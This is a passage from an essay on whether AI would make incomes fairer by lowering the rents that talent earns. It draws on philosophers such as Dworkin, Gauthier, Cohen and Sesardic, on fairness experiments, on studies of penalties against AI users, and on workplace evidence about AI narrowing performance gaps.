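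Dworkin also stressed that which talents make people rich depends on time and place. A critical review from the Independent Institute quotes him calling these talents "contingent in a hundred dimensions". Until recently, for example, throwing a ball through a hoop earned almost nothing. If AI makes a lawyer's memory for precedents less valuable, she suffers the kind of bad luck that Dworkin's insurance covers.

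### Who has a right to a rent

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that people own their talents but not the rents those talents bring. His example, described in Baião's *Are Chamberlain and Gretzky entitled to their earnings?* (2014), was the ice hockey star Wayne Gretzky. Gretzky has a right to play or not, and to the smallest salary that would make him play as well as he does. The rest is rent, which exists because other people love hockey and cannot play like him, and he is responsible for neither. Gauthier would allow a tax on this rent only if it didn't change what Gretzky chose to do or reduce what society produced. He would divide the proceeds among the people who cooperate in production, whereas Rawls would favour the worst-off.

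G. A. Cohen objected that nearly every price depends on what other people want, so this reasoning would justify taxing almost all income. Gauthier could reply that a cleaner's pay contains much less rent than Gretzky's, so taxing her pay would change what she does. His rule would be hard to apply, though, because only Gretzky knows the smallest salary he would accept, and he has a reason to exaggerate it.

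Mack (1992), in *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent*, adds that rents help direct talent to where people most want it. Suppose the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain would play for $30,003, and fans in Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Shreveport can all afford that. If no city may offer more, the offers don't show which city values him most, and somebody has to decide where he plays some other way.

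AI avoids several of these difficulties because the lawyer's clients go elsewhere, as Nozick thinks they have a right to do. Nobody needs to estimate what she would accept or take money she has earned. Mack's point about directing talent also matters less when ability is plentiful. So an egalitarian who worries about how governments would tax rents can still welcome a technology that reduces those rents.

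People can object to rents without being egalitarians. In *Do People Deserve their Economic Rents?*, Mulligan (2018) says he doesn't care about inequality as such, only about whether people's rewards match their contributions. He argues that rents are undeserved and that a government could confiscate them without harming the economy, since paying a rent doesn't produce any extra work. He accepts that rents are hard to measure. The baseball pitcher Clayton Kershaw earned $33 million a year and would probably have played for much less, but he might have quit in protest if offered $10 million. Mulligan thinks a superstar deserves to earn more than lesser performers in proportion to the difference in ability, but doesn't deserve the extra that comes from having no close competitors. He would give the confiscated money to people who earn less than they deserve rather than spread it evenly.

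Mulligan sorts rents into six types, and AI would probably reduce only some of them. The last column below is an inference from how each rent arises, not part of his paper.

| Source of the rent | Example | Would it fall if ability became cheap? |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural advantages unrelated to the work** | A good-looking surgeon earns more than an equally skilled plain one | Probably not |
| **Connections** | A chief executive influences the directors who set her pay | Probably not |
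| **Lucky results** | A reckless manager spends all his firm's cash on oil just before the price soars | Probably not |
| **Natural scarcity** | Land and some superstars' talents | Yes for talent, no for land |
| **Artificial scarcity** | Professional certificates that keep rivals out | Only if the rules allow AI or other people to do the work |
| **Unproductive finance** | A hedge fund makes money from market quirks without adding to output | Unclear |

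So even if much high pay is rent, AI may be unable to remove much of it. If pay for ability falls, looks and connections could account for a larger share of the remaining inequality. Mulligan cites a study by the economists Daniel Hamermesh and Jeff Biddle, who found that plain workers earned 9% less and beautiful workers 5% more than others with similar education and experience.

### Work that talented people threaten to withhold

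High earners often say that they would work less for less money. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, examined this claim after the British finance minister Nigel Lawson cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40% in 1988. Defenders of the cut argued that talented people would produce more and the poorest would gain. Cohen didn't dispute these predictions, and he accepted Rawls's rule that an inequality can be just if it doesn't hurt the worst-off. But he asked whether talented people were themselves making the predictions true by choosing to work less for less money.

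Cohen compared the argument for the tax cut with an argument for paying a ransom: children should be with their parents, and this child will come home only if the parents pay, so they should pay. A friend of the family can decently say this, but the kidnapper can't, because he is the one keeping the child away. Cohen granted that refusing to work differs greatly from holding a hostage. But he thought a rich lawyer who tells a cleaner "I'll work less if taxes rise" ought to be able to explain why. If the lawyer believed that inequality should serve the worst-off, she could do the same work without the extra money. Cohen accepted higher pay for unpleasant jobs, because it need not leave anyone better off than others overall.

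Rawls's defenders reply that the difference principle applies to laws and institutions, and that within just rules people may try to earn more. A government must also set taxes according to how generous lawyers actually are. Cohen's argument therefore works better as a criticism of high earners than as a guide to tax rates. But if AI can draft the contract, the lawyer's threat to work less loses most of its power, whatever she believes about justice.

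### Bruenig on the end of intelligence as merit

Matt Bruenig, a left-wing American writer, has applied these ideas to AI most directly. In *Will AI Destroy the Meritocracy?*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, Bruenig (2026) observes that the traits that count as merit depend on the technology of the day. When production relied on muscle, strong people produced more. Once machines took over much of the heavy work, intelligence became the trait that earned the most. Bruenig thinks people have read far too much into this accident, even believing that high earners are better people. He sees the most extreme version in Silicon Valley, where some programmers whose skills happened to pay well from the 1990s onwards think they are historic geniuses.

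For a few dollars, AI can already do coding tasks that used to cost employers large sums. Bruenig imagines this happening across most highly paid mental work, until being clever is worth about as much as being able to multiply four-digit numbers in one's head. He finds this idea "quite thrilling". He mainly hopes it will change what people believe about pay, which sets his argument apart from Gauthier's and Mulligan's. He thinks it absurd that anyone feels entitled to twenty times another person's income for being smarter, and expects that feeling to fade once the smarter person's work no longer sells for much more.

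Bruenig also worries that people will adopt some other marker of merit and end up just as unequal. The history he tells supports this worry, since intelligence replaced strength and large inequalities continued. Sesardic (1993), in *Egalitarianism and Natural Lottery*, compares inequalities to Russian dolls, because removing one usually reveals another inside. In a small example from Karabel's study, college officials added "character" to their admissions criteria.

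The new marker could be willingness to work. In *Three More Thoughts on AI* (2026), the blog post that became the Jacobin essay, Bruenig imagines a future in which machines do nearly everything but many people still like having a boss and a routine. He sees no harm in giving them make-believe jobs, noting that some people already enjoy truck-driving simulators. But he fears that a society that still believes people must earn their living would force these jobs on everyone. A taste for learning could be another marker. Bruenig expects curious people to use AI as a patient tutor and others to use it to avoid learning, which would widen the gap between them.

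A new marker needn't produce gaps as large as the old one did. In Rosen's theory, enormous pay requires an ability that is rare and can serve many customers at once. If patience with sick people became the most valued trait, the best nurses might earn well, but each could still care for only a few patients a day. If the marker were ownership of the machines, the gaps could still be large, because ownership has no such limit.

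### Losing the rewards of effort

AI can reduce what a skill earns whether the skill came from talent or from work. Suppose two translators each earn $90,000. One has a gift for languages and needed two years to learn the job, while the other studied in the evenings for eight years. A good translation program cuts both incomes to $50,000. A luck egalitarian doesn't object to the first translator losing what her gift earned, but the second has lost a reward for a choice he made, which makes the result less fair by the theory's own standard.

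The theory's defenders can partly answer this. Twin studies suggest that willingness to practise is partly inborn, so the second translator's income was not purely a reward for choice either. Many cleaners also work as hard as the translators without ever earning $90,000. Luck egalitarians can add that the second translator deserves help because he couldn't have foreseen the program when he began studying, and that the public would owe him this help, not his former clients. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026), Bruenig looks to the welfare state to support people who lose their income in this way.

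These replies make the loss easier to accept, but they don't show that AI specifically reduces the rewards of luck. A tax based on Dworkin's principles would at least be meant to spare income that comes from people's choices, whereas a technology lowers the price of whatever it can copy. Learned routines may be easier to copy than unusual gifts, and if so, hard-working people would lose more than talented ones.

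In a joint paper, Brouwer and Mulligan argue that luck egalitarianism sometimes fails to reward people justly for valuable contributions that came from brute luck. On their view, the gifted translator had a claim to be paid for good translations, whatever the origin of her gift. This repeats the dispute between Rawls and the defenders of desert, and someone who sided with Mulligan in that dispute will also reject the egalitarian premise about luck.

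### Pay that draws people into training

Some high pay looks like rent only after the training is over. Economists call this a quasi-rent. Mulligan gives the example of a drug company, which could sell pills it has already developed for far less than it does, but wouldn't have paid for the research without expecting a high price. He makes the same argument about the years Kershaw spent practising his curveball. Mack adds that people sometimes choose a skill because they expect it to be scarce, so Gauthier is wrong to treat scarcity as a pure accident from the earner's point of view.

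The lawyer earns $180,000 a year more than it would take to keep her in her job. Suppose $60,000 of that repays her seven years of study and the other $120,000 is rent. If AI cuts her salary from $300,000 to $200,000, she loses only rent. If it cuts her salary to $150,000, she loses all her rent and half the return on her training. She will stay, because she has already done the studying, but a student choosing a career would see that law no longer repays the years of study. An observer who looked only at practising lawyers would conclude that the cut did no harm.

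The egalitarian can reply that if AI does the work well enough, society needs fewer people to train for it, and a smaller reward will attract them. Where people still need to train, the state or an employer could pay them to study. Many eighteen-year-olds might become lawyers, so one of them can't bargain for the high salary that a rare, fully trained lawyer can demand. Tumin remarks that parents usually pay for professional training, which suggests that much of the later pay rewards a sacrifice the student never made.

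Paying students directly would meet most of the objection, but only if governments or firms did it before salaries fell. The difficult case is work that AI usually does well but that still needs an expert to catch the rare serious mistake. Low pay might discourage people from gaining that expertise, and the shortage would appear only years later, when the current experts retired.

### Where the wrong occurs

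Talent can lead to success at school, success at school to a good job, and a good job to a high income. Sesardic argues that egalitarians who object to the resulting inequality must be able to say at which stage the injustice happens, and that no stage is a satisfactory answer.

If the distribution of talents at birth is itself unjust, people with less talent would seem to have a claim on the talents of others. That sounds harmless only because talents can't be transferred. Sesardic quotes an example of Cohen's in which doctors can easily transplant eyes and the state holds a lottery to decide which sighted people must give one eye to the blind. Most people reject the lottery even though nobody deserves good eyes.

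If the wrong occurs when talented children do better at school, the remedy would be to hold them back. Sesardic cites Kurt Vonnegut's story "Harrison Bergeron", in which the law makes clever people wear a radio that blasts noise into their ears every twenty seconds so that they can't think for long. If the wrong occurs when good students get good jobs, employers would have to stop choosing by competence. Few egalitarians want surgeons chosen at random, though the Netherlands did choose medical students by a lottery weighted in favour of those with higher marks.

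Most egalitarians do want to intervene at the remaining step, from jobs to incomes. Sesardic finds this strange. If inequality is wrong because it began with undeserved talent, intervening only at the last step is like banning the sale of stolen goods while permitting theft. He suspects that egalitarians choose this step because intervening earlier would violate their other principles.

An egalitarian can argue that some results are unfair even though nobody did anything wrong to produce them. Cohen, as Baião recounts, imagined his rolling pin rolling out of his door, down a hill and into a neighbour's house, where the neighbour mistakes it for one she had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, but the neighbour now has something that isn't hers. Rawls similarly thought that the natural distribution of talents was neither just nor unjust, and that justice concerns how institutions deal with it.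 No theft occurs when one child is born with a better memory than another, so the comparison with stolen goods fails. It also makes sense to intervene where it does the least harm, and taking money from a lawyer harms her much less than taking her eye or keeping her out of school.

Sesardic does expose a gap in arguments that mention only income. Talented people also get more interesting work and more respect, and a luck egalitarian has no obvious reason to ignore these advantages. Nagel saw this, so he wanted to separate both esteem and money from professional posts.

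Sesardic doesn't consider that AI could also weaken the link between talent and performance without holding anyone back, for example by letting a person with a poor memory draft a sound contract. The child with the better memory could still read, study and become a lawyer, but other people could do the same job.

### Levelling down

Levelling down means reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. If AI halves a lawyer's pay and a cleaner gains nothing, the gap between them shrinks, but it is hard to see what has improved. Cohen says that egalitarians of his kind would not want this. Their starting question is why some people are badly off when others are so well off, and making the well-off poorer doesn't answer it. He also says that they have no strong view about inequality between millionaires and billionaires.

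Some egalitarians accept that levelling down is an improvement in one respect, though worse overall. The British philosopher Derek Parfit describes another position in his lecture "Equality or Priority?", using an example from Nagel. A parent can either greatly benefit a healthy child or give a smaller benefit to one who is worse off, and Nagel thinks helping the second is more urgent. Parfit points out that someone can agree with Nagel without caring about equality at all, if they think benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. A person with this view sees nothing good in levelling down, since nobody benefits. Sesardic similarly suggests that people who pity the untalented are responding to hardship, not inequality.

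AI seldom levels down in the strict sense, because somebody usually gains when work gets cheaper. Suppose a law firm employs ten lawyers at $300,000 each, and AI lets it employ equally good ones for $200,000. The firm saves $1 million a year. If competition forces it to cut its fees, its clients gain, perhaps including some people who couldn't afford a lawyer before. Otherwise the owners keep the $1 million, and the rent passes from lawyers to people who are probably richer.

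Other writers in Jacobin expect owners to gain at workers' expense. In *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026), Nuno Teles argues that employers will use AI to simplify jobs and hold down pay unless workers organise to stop them. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) goes further and describes AI as a weapon designed to cheapen labour. If they are right, the gap between lawyers and cleaners would shrink while the gap between both groups and the firm's owners grew. Luck egalitarians could object to the larger gap, at least where the owners inherited their shares. But Brouwer and Mulligan point out that luck egalitarianism can't account for injustices that don't depend on comparing people. For example, comparing workers with each other wouldn't show that employers had underpaid them all by the same amount.

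Levelling down is therefore a serious objection to counting the lawyer's loss as a gain in itself. It is a weaker objection to the argument that cheaper ability would help people who need the lawyer's services, but that argument needs evidence that the savings reach them. Bruenig has a further reply, because he hopes that clever people will stop thinking themselves superior. Status is relative, so if lawyers lose some, cleaners gain some even when their pay stays the same. This would partly answer Sandel's complaint about humiliation, provided no new marker of merit takes over.

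### Lacking a talent and lacking a chance

Technology companies make a similar case by appealing to democracy. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that image generators are "a little bit of a bummer" for artists but have benefited society by letting more people create. Boyd (2025) replies in *Should AI Democratize Art?* that this confuses two reasons why people can't do something. Some people can't play basketball because their neighbourhood has no court, and building one corrects an injustice. Many more can play but not well enough to turn professional. A league could give them artificial limbs that made them jump higher and shoot straighter, but Boyd doubts that this would be worth doing. He compares AI art to the limbs, because most people who use it lack skill or practice rather than the chance to paint.

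Boyd says that opening up an activity is desirable when people lack opportunities for reasons outside their control. He also accepts that genes partly determine who can play basketball at the highest level. A luck egalitarian will answer that, by his own test, lacking talent is as much outside a person's control as lacking a court. His position is stronger for people who could have learned to draw but didn't bother, since practice was within their control.

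The basketball example also depends on what basketball is for. People watch it to see what players can do, so artificial limbs would spoil it. A client, by contrast, wants a contract that will hold up in court and doesn't care whether it was hard to draft. Glasses help people with weak eyes to drive, and nobody complains that they devalue good eyesight. Boyd's objection is therefore strong for sport and much art, where people partly value the achievement itself, but weak for most paid work.

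He argues more convincingly that an image generator mostly paints in a person's place rather than helping her to paint. The same may be true of legal work. A cleaner who uses AI to check her tenancy agreement gets advice she couldn't have afforded before, which benefits her as a tenant. But it doesn't give her a lawyer's skill or change her job.

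## What people judge to be fair in experiments

Philosophers arguing about talent and pay often describe a case, such as fans paying an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, and rely on readers to judge what is fair. Economists have studied what people judge to be fair by giving them control over money that others have earned.

In the standard experiment, two strangers do the same dull task online and end up with different earnings. The researcher decides whether the higher earner is chosen by lottery or for completing more tasks. A third person, called a spectator, learns what happened and may move money from one worker to the other. She gains nothing either way, so researchers treat her decision as her view of what is fair. If spectators even out earnings after a lottery but not when the higher earner completed more tasks, they object to gaps that come from luck but accept those that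 come from performance.

### Which causes of inequality people accept

In *Responsibility for what?*, Cappelen, Sørensen and Tungodden (2010) separated three causes of a person's earnings: how long they worked, how much they produced per minute, and the price they got for each unit. The participants, who were business students and former students, divided money between themselves and another person, so the economists also had to estimate how much weight each participant gave to fairness relative to their own gain.

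Two invented workers show what each view implies. Nora works for 30 minutes, finishes four tasks a minute and gets 20 cents per task, so she earns $24. Tom works for 60 minutes, finishes one task a minute and gets 10 cents per task, so he earns $6. Together they earn $30.

| View | What workers answer for | Nora | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Libertarian** | Time, speed and price | $24 | $6 |
| **Meritocratic** | Time and speed | $20 | $10 |
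| **Only choices count** | Time | $10 | $20 |
| **Strictly egalitarian** | Nothing | $15 | $15 |

A luck egalitarian would favour something like the $10 and $20 split, because Tom chose to work longer, while Nora's speed depends partly on talent. Drucker (2025), in *Difficult Merits*, reports that the share of participants who took this view, holding others responsible for their working time but not for their speed, was too small to distinguish from zero.

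*Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, 2020) compared how about 1,000 Americans and about 1,000 Norwegians, acting as spectators, redistributed money between pairs of workers. In each pair, one worker had earned $6 and the other nothing. Some spectators learned that a lottery had decided this, and others that the higher earner had been more productive. For a third group, a lottery had also decided the earnings, but every dollar they gave the poorer worker took two dollars from the richer one.

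The economists inferred how common each view was by comparing the groups. If 70% of spectators let a more productive worker keep the larger share and 30% let a lottery winner do so, then about 40% must be meritocrats, who think performance justifies a gap but luck doesn't. This was the most common view in both countries, held by roughly two-fifths of people. More Americans were libertarians, who let even a lottery winner keep the money, and more Norwegians were egalitarians, who split the money equally whatever had caused the gap. Americans and Norwegians gave similar weight to the cost of redistribution.

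The same economists and others later ran a similar experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. They found that the source of a gap affected people's choices much more than the cost of reducing it, although views of what was fair varied widely between countries (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025, *Fairness Across the World*).

Many people also accept very large gaps that come from small differences in performance. Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Winner-Takes-All Competitions*, showed more than 7,000 Americans contests in which the winner took everything, and most tolerated the extreme inequality even when the winner had only just beaten the runner-up. The margin of victory mattered much less than whether performance or luck had produced the gap. These spectators would probably accept the fortune of Rosen's best singer, even though she is only slightly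 better than the runner-up.

### Effort under unequal incentives

Rewarding effort seems fairest when everyone has the same reason to work hard. Andre (2023), in *Shallow Meritocracy*, tested whether Americans make allowances when people's incentives differ. He hired people to look up email addresses, and a lottery set their pay at either 50 cents or 10 cents per task. Workers who knew they would get 50 cents completed 16.8 tasks on average, and those who knew they would get 10 cents completed 5.0.

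Andre then asked 653 spectators to divide the earnings of pairs in which one worker had the high rate and the other the low rate. Half the spectators judged workers who had learned their rates only after they finished. Those workers had faced the same odds, so any who did more than their partner were more willing to work. The other spectators judged workers who had known their rates from the start, so the low rate could have discouraged one of them. Both groups saw the same combinations of completed tasks, such as 35 by one worker and 15 by the other.

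The worker on the low rate received 43.6% of the money from the second group and 44.1% from the first, though he should have received more from the second if spectators corrected for discouragement. Without any redistribution he would have had 31.9%, so spectators compensated him for the low rate itself but not for its effect on how hard he worked. The result was precise enough to rule out extra compensation for discouragement of more than 0.8% of the pair's earnings.

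The spectators knew that higher pay increased effort. They guessed that the high rate led people to complete 3.46 times as many tasks, and the true figure was 3.33. Reminding them of this just before they divided the money made no difference. But they couldn't know what a particular worker would have done at the higher rate. Andre therefore recruited new workers who committed in advance to a number of tasks at each rate, and he told some spectators what the low-paid worker had promised to do for 50 cents. Spectators who learned that he would have matched his better-paid partner gave him 9.7 percentage points more than spectators who learned that he would have done no extra work, which almost doubled his share.

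Andre estimates that 40% of Americans would still reward people for the work they actually did, even if they knew that unequal pay had caused the difference in work. One spectator who did this explained, "I went with what was. Not what could've been." Another 28% would reward the work each person would have done in equal circumstances, which is close to Roemer's idea of comparing people only with others of the same background. Libertarians make up 16% and egalitarians 15%.

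People also judge familiar kinds of disadvantage this way. Andre described a Black employee who had no chance of promotion because of discrimination and didn't work hard for it. Of the people who read this, 81% thought the discrimination was unfair, but 96% thought the unequal result was fair. They would probably say the same about the cleaner's daughter who takes a short vocational course, since nobody can prove that she would have stayed on at school if her parents had been lawyers.

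### Talent compared with effort

Talent and effort are hard to separate in a laboratory because both show up as more work done. To address this, Drucker compared an obstacle that the experimenter imposed with a difference between the workers themselves. Her 500 participants, all living in the United States, turned letters into numbers using a key.

In one experiment, she randomly gave people codes of two, three or four letters. Those with the longest codes completed 47.6 tasks in 15 minutes, compared with 96.0 for those with the shortest. Spectators partly compensated people with harder tasks, raising their average share of a pair's income from 39% to 44%. In the other experiment, everyone had three-letter codes, and spectators saw how fast each person had been in a short speed test. The slower worker in each pair had earned 44% of the income on average and still had 44% after the spectators'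 decisions. The speed test measures ability imperfectly, since some people may not have tried their hardest, and spectators may have assumed the slower workers were lazy.

In an experiment that Drucker summarises, workers did a mathematical task, and Pogliano told some spectators that genes play a large part in such performance and others that genes play a small part. Those who heard that genes play a large part gave significantly more to the weaker worker. This fits Rawls's expectation that people who reflect on the origins of talent will be less willing to reward it.

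*The Talent Paradox* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2026) found a limit to that effect. In a large American survey, people accepted inequality from talent more readily than inequality from luck, even after the researchers adjusted for how much control people thought a person has over each. An experiment suggested that this was because spectators seemed to think that someone who has acted on a talent owns what it brings, even though he did nothing to get the talent. It made no difference whether the talent depended on a personal characteristic or an impersonal one.

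These results fit together if people ask both whether a worker could have done otherwise and whether he did something to earn the money. Learning that talent is genetic changes the answer to the first question but not the second. Nozick similarly says that people may keep what they fairly earn from talents they don't deserve, and Mulligan cites findings of this kind in defence of desert. But ordinary people are less strict than Mulligan about a fair start. Andre's readers, for example, accepted the result of a promotion contest that one employee could not win.

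### Workers who use AI

In experiments, participants who set workers' pay gave less to those who had used AI tools, even when the work was equally good. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) first reported this in 11 studies and traced it to a belief that AI users deserve less credit. The participants were therefore not rewarding performance alone.

The latest version of *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 studies and 4,956 people, and finds that people set lower pay for workers who used AI. This held across several kinds of work and forms of payment, regardless of how people rated the quality of the result. It also held when participants paid real money to gig workers, who are hired for single jobs. Participants paid less because they believed that AI users had made less effort and that the main ideas in the work were not theirs.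 Workers who did the creative part of a job themselves recovered most of the lost pay. Employment contracts that forbid pay cuts also reduced the penalty.

Some people will pay to take money away from AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) hired British participants to count emojis in five crowded pictures, with a £1 bonus for getting all five right. Some could press a button to see a correct answer from an AI model. The researchers then gave 491 other people 40 pence each and let them destroy five pence of a worker's bonus for every penny they spent. Nobody received the destroyed money. All the workers being judged had earned the full bonus, so any difference in how much was destroyed came from how the workers had got their answers.

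On average, people destroyed about 10% of the bonus of workers who had no access to AI, which suggests that a few participants enjoy causing losses or misunderstood the game. The figure rose with each extra use of AI, to 36% for workers who used it on all five pictures. Workers who said they had not used AI lost slightly more than workers whose records proved it. Regular users of AI models were more lenient toward heavy use by others. Participants could express their anger for little money, though, because destroying a whole bonus cost 20 pence and only one of each person's 13 decisions counted. Counting emojis is also pure drudgery, so using AI for it removes the worker's only contribution.

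Lower pay for AI users may partly reflect a guess about their skill rather than a view about what they deserve. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers scored the profiles of 20 others, which showed how accurate each person had been on a first job and how often they had relied on AI. The researcher paid the workers for correctly predicting results on a second job, so they had a financial reason to ignore any moral disapproval. They still marked down people who had relied more on AI, although managers had judged them by the same information. Someone who sees a lawyer rely on AI may reasonably expect her to do worse without it.

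This explanation probably covers part of the effect, but it doesn't fit the emoji experiment, in which nobody would work with the targets again. Character also seems to matter. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* describes a study by Jessica Reif and colleagues in which 1,215 people read about imaginary employees and rated those who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got the same help from a colleague.

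All these participants were judging a person who had used AI. Whether they would object to a pay gap that AI caused is a separate question, which the standard design could test by using a lottery to decide which of two workers gets an AI tool. The other experiments suggest that spectators who compensated for longer codes would probably compensate the worker without the tool, since the lottery gave him a harder job. But if workers could choose whether to learn to use AI, many spectators would probably accept the gap, even if some workers had much less time or money to learn.

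### From people's judgments to justice

Experiments can show when philosophers who claim to speak for common sense are wrong. It is false that most Americans see talent as mere luck. If people wanted to reward only effort, it would be hard to explain why spectators gave slow workers nothing extra. Views about fairness also affect which policies voters will tolerate. A tax on high earners may be just and still fail because people think they worked for their money.

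It is harder to infer what is fair from what people think is fair. Andre says he studied the judgments people make, and he leaves open which are right. If majority opinion settled the matter, the same $6 gap could be just in the United States and unjust in Norway. Opinion does carry some weight in Rawls's method, which tests a theory of justice against the judgments people hold after reflection. But a spectator who spends a minute dividing a few dollars between strangers has not reflected much. Some of Andre's spectators changed their decisions when they knew what a worker would have done, which suggests their first answers were partly due to missing information. The 40% who would not have changed their decisions are better evidence of a settled view.

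People's own success also affects their judgments. *Misperceiving economic success* (2025) describes an American experiment in which receiving a reward made people more likely to think that success depends on effort, and this belief changed how much inequality they accepted. Successful participants preferred not to find out the real reasons for their success. In Drucker's experiment, some participants divided joint income between themselves and a partner. Those with harder tasks took extra as compensation, while those with easier tasks gave up nothing. A lawyer's opinion of legal salaries is therefore less informative than the opinion of someone with no stake in them, and the same problem affects opinions about taxes, in which most voters have a stake.

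People can also feel fairly treated when that feeling is misplaced. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 382 people did repeated production tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or a mixture of both. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, yet the workers felt no less fairly treated and were no less motivated. They reacted less emotionally to a bad rating from a machine than to one from a person. An employer could take advantage of that to pay people less for the same work without complaints.

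## How AI changes the gap between stronger and weaker workers on a task

The egalitarian case for AI rests on the assumption that it will let many people do what only a few could do before. In an essay for the magazine UnHerd, the American economist Glenn Loury (2026) writes that AI will increase the advantage of more able people if it complements ability, and reduce that advantage if it substitutes for ability.

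Loury's example of a complement is a top lawyer who uses AI to search far more case law and draft arguments faster, while relying on her own judgement about what matters. His example of a substitute is eyeglasses. Bad eyesight once kept people from reading, driving and doing fine craftwork. Glasses made poor eyesight irrelevant to most jobs, though they gave no one exceptional sight. AI could likewise be "a corrective lens for the mind", and a nurse with diagnostic software might come close to some of a specialist's judgements.

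Loury thinks the same AI tool can narrow or widen gaps between workers, depending on who uses it. A junior analyst who asks AI for a financial report gets a polished document in seconds, but an experienced analyst is more likely to notice when its assumptions make no sense. He therefore expects AI to widen gaps in the near to medium term, before any equalising effect spreads. This forecast isn't based on measurements, and the comparison of AI with glasses is inexact, because glasses do nothing for people who already see well. AI can help both stronger and weaker workers, so the gap between them depends on who gains more.

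### Measuring who gains more

A simple formula separates the two cases:

assisted score = m + k × unassisted score

Here m is the score that AI would give someone who would get zero alone, and k is how many times as large the gap between two people's scores is when both use AI. A 40-point gap without AI becomes 40 × k points with it. The gap narrows if k is below 1, making AI a substitute for ability, and widens if k is above 1, making AI a complement.

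Suppose a worker's score with AI is m plus k times their score alone, and two workers score 40 and 80 alone. If m is 50 and k is 0.5, they score 70 and 90 with AI, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20. If m is 0 and k is 1.25, they score 50 and 100, and the gap grows to 50 points. Both workers improve in both cases, so an average improvement doesn't show whether the gap has grown or shrunk.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) provides the numbers needed to calculate m and k. The economists gave 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 an email from an imaginary boss at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. Each person had to use a short report to identify what had gone wrong with the business, suggest a remedy and write a reply. About half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4.1,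 an OpenAI model from 2025. The economists compared people who had completed less than half of a degree or college course, including those who had never started one, with people who had gone further.

Scores are in standard deviations, with zero set at the average for less-educated people without AI. More-educated people without AI averaged 0.548. With AI, the less-educated group averaged 1.242 and the more-educated group about 1.38, a gap of 0.139. So m is 1.242, and k is 0.139 ÷ 0.548, or about 0.25. AI removed about three-quarters of the advantage associated with education, and less-educated people with AI scored much higher than more-educated people without it.

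A straight line always fits two averages, so this calculation can't show that the formula holds for each person. Taken literally, the formula implies that somebody who scored about 1.7 standard deviations above the less-educated average without AI would gain nothing from using it, and anyone who scored higher would do worse with it. The remaining gap of 0.139 is small enough that it could be due to chance. The gap doesn't seem to have narrowed because the test was too easy, since only 13% of the less-educated people and 21% of the more-educated people reached the highest band of scores with AI.

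### Other tasks on which the gap narrowed

The best evidence from a real workplace comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 support agents at a large software company as the company introduced an AI tool in stages. The tool, built on an early OpenAI GPT model, read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. With the tool, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents solved about 30% more. Agents with the tool and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

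The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. The formula with a low k would predict roughly this, because someone better than the tool has little to gain by following it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba that also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of the best agents.

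Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the tool spread the best agents' methods to other agents. Machine-learning systems learn patterns from examples of good and bad work. After the company introduced the tool, less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones. This affects rents, because a skill stops being scarce if an employer can copy it from the records of the people who have it. The economists ask whether firms should pay workers for supplying that data. They add that future versions of the tool may handle new problems less well if the best agents contribute fewer original ideas.

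Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar pattern in more highly paid work. They tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Harvard Business School AI Institute, 2026) describes one task, which was to develop ideas for a new product and plan how to sell it. Consultants who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier test improved by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%. An earlier draft of the study reported gains of 43% and 17%, which people still quote.

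The gap in points can grow even when weaker workers gain more in percentage terms. If the weaker half had scored 2 and the stronger half 10, gains of 31% and 11% would take them to 2.62 and 11.1, and the gap would grow from 8 to about 8.5. With those percentage gains, the gap narrows only if the stronger half began with less than about 2.8 times the weaker half's score. That is very likely among consultants selected by the same firm, but it might not be true of a whole country's workforce.

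The consultants also worked on a case about a company's brands. GPT-4 processed the spreadsheet figures correctly but missed a clue in the interview notes, and many consultants trusted its analysis, which was well written but wrong. Among consultants without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used it and also received a short introduction to writing instructions for AI.

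*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) separates people's ability from the difficulty of the questions they answer. It uses data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Working alone, people got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's chance of a right answer by 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 16, even though Llama alone did worse than the average person.

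The weakest people gained the most, and the variance in performance shrank by 59%, so the standard deviation fell by about a third. An extra unit of ability was worth 0.46 times as much with AI as without it, which corresponds to a k of about 0.5. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.77. The gap narrowed partly because people who already answered most questions correctly had little room to improve.

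People's rankings also changed. Unassisted performance was only moderately correlated with performance using AI, so the people who did best without AI usually, but not always, stayed near the top. The simple formula leaves this out because it gives any two people with the same unassisted score the same score with AI. A fuller version would need another term for skill at using AI.

### What remains when the AI is gone

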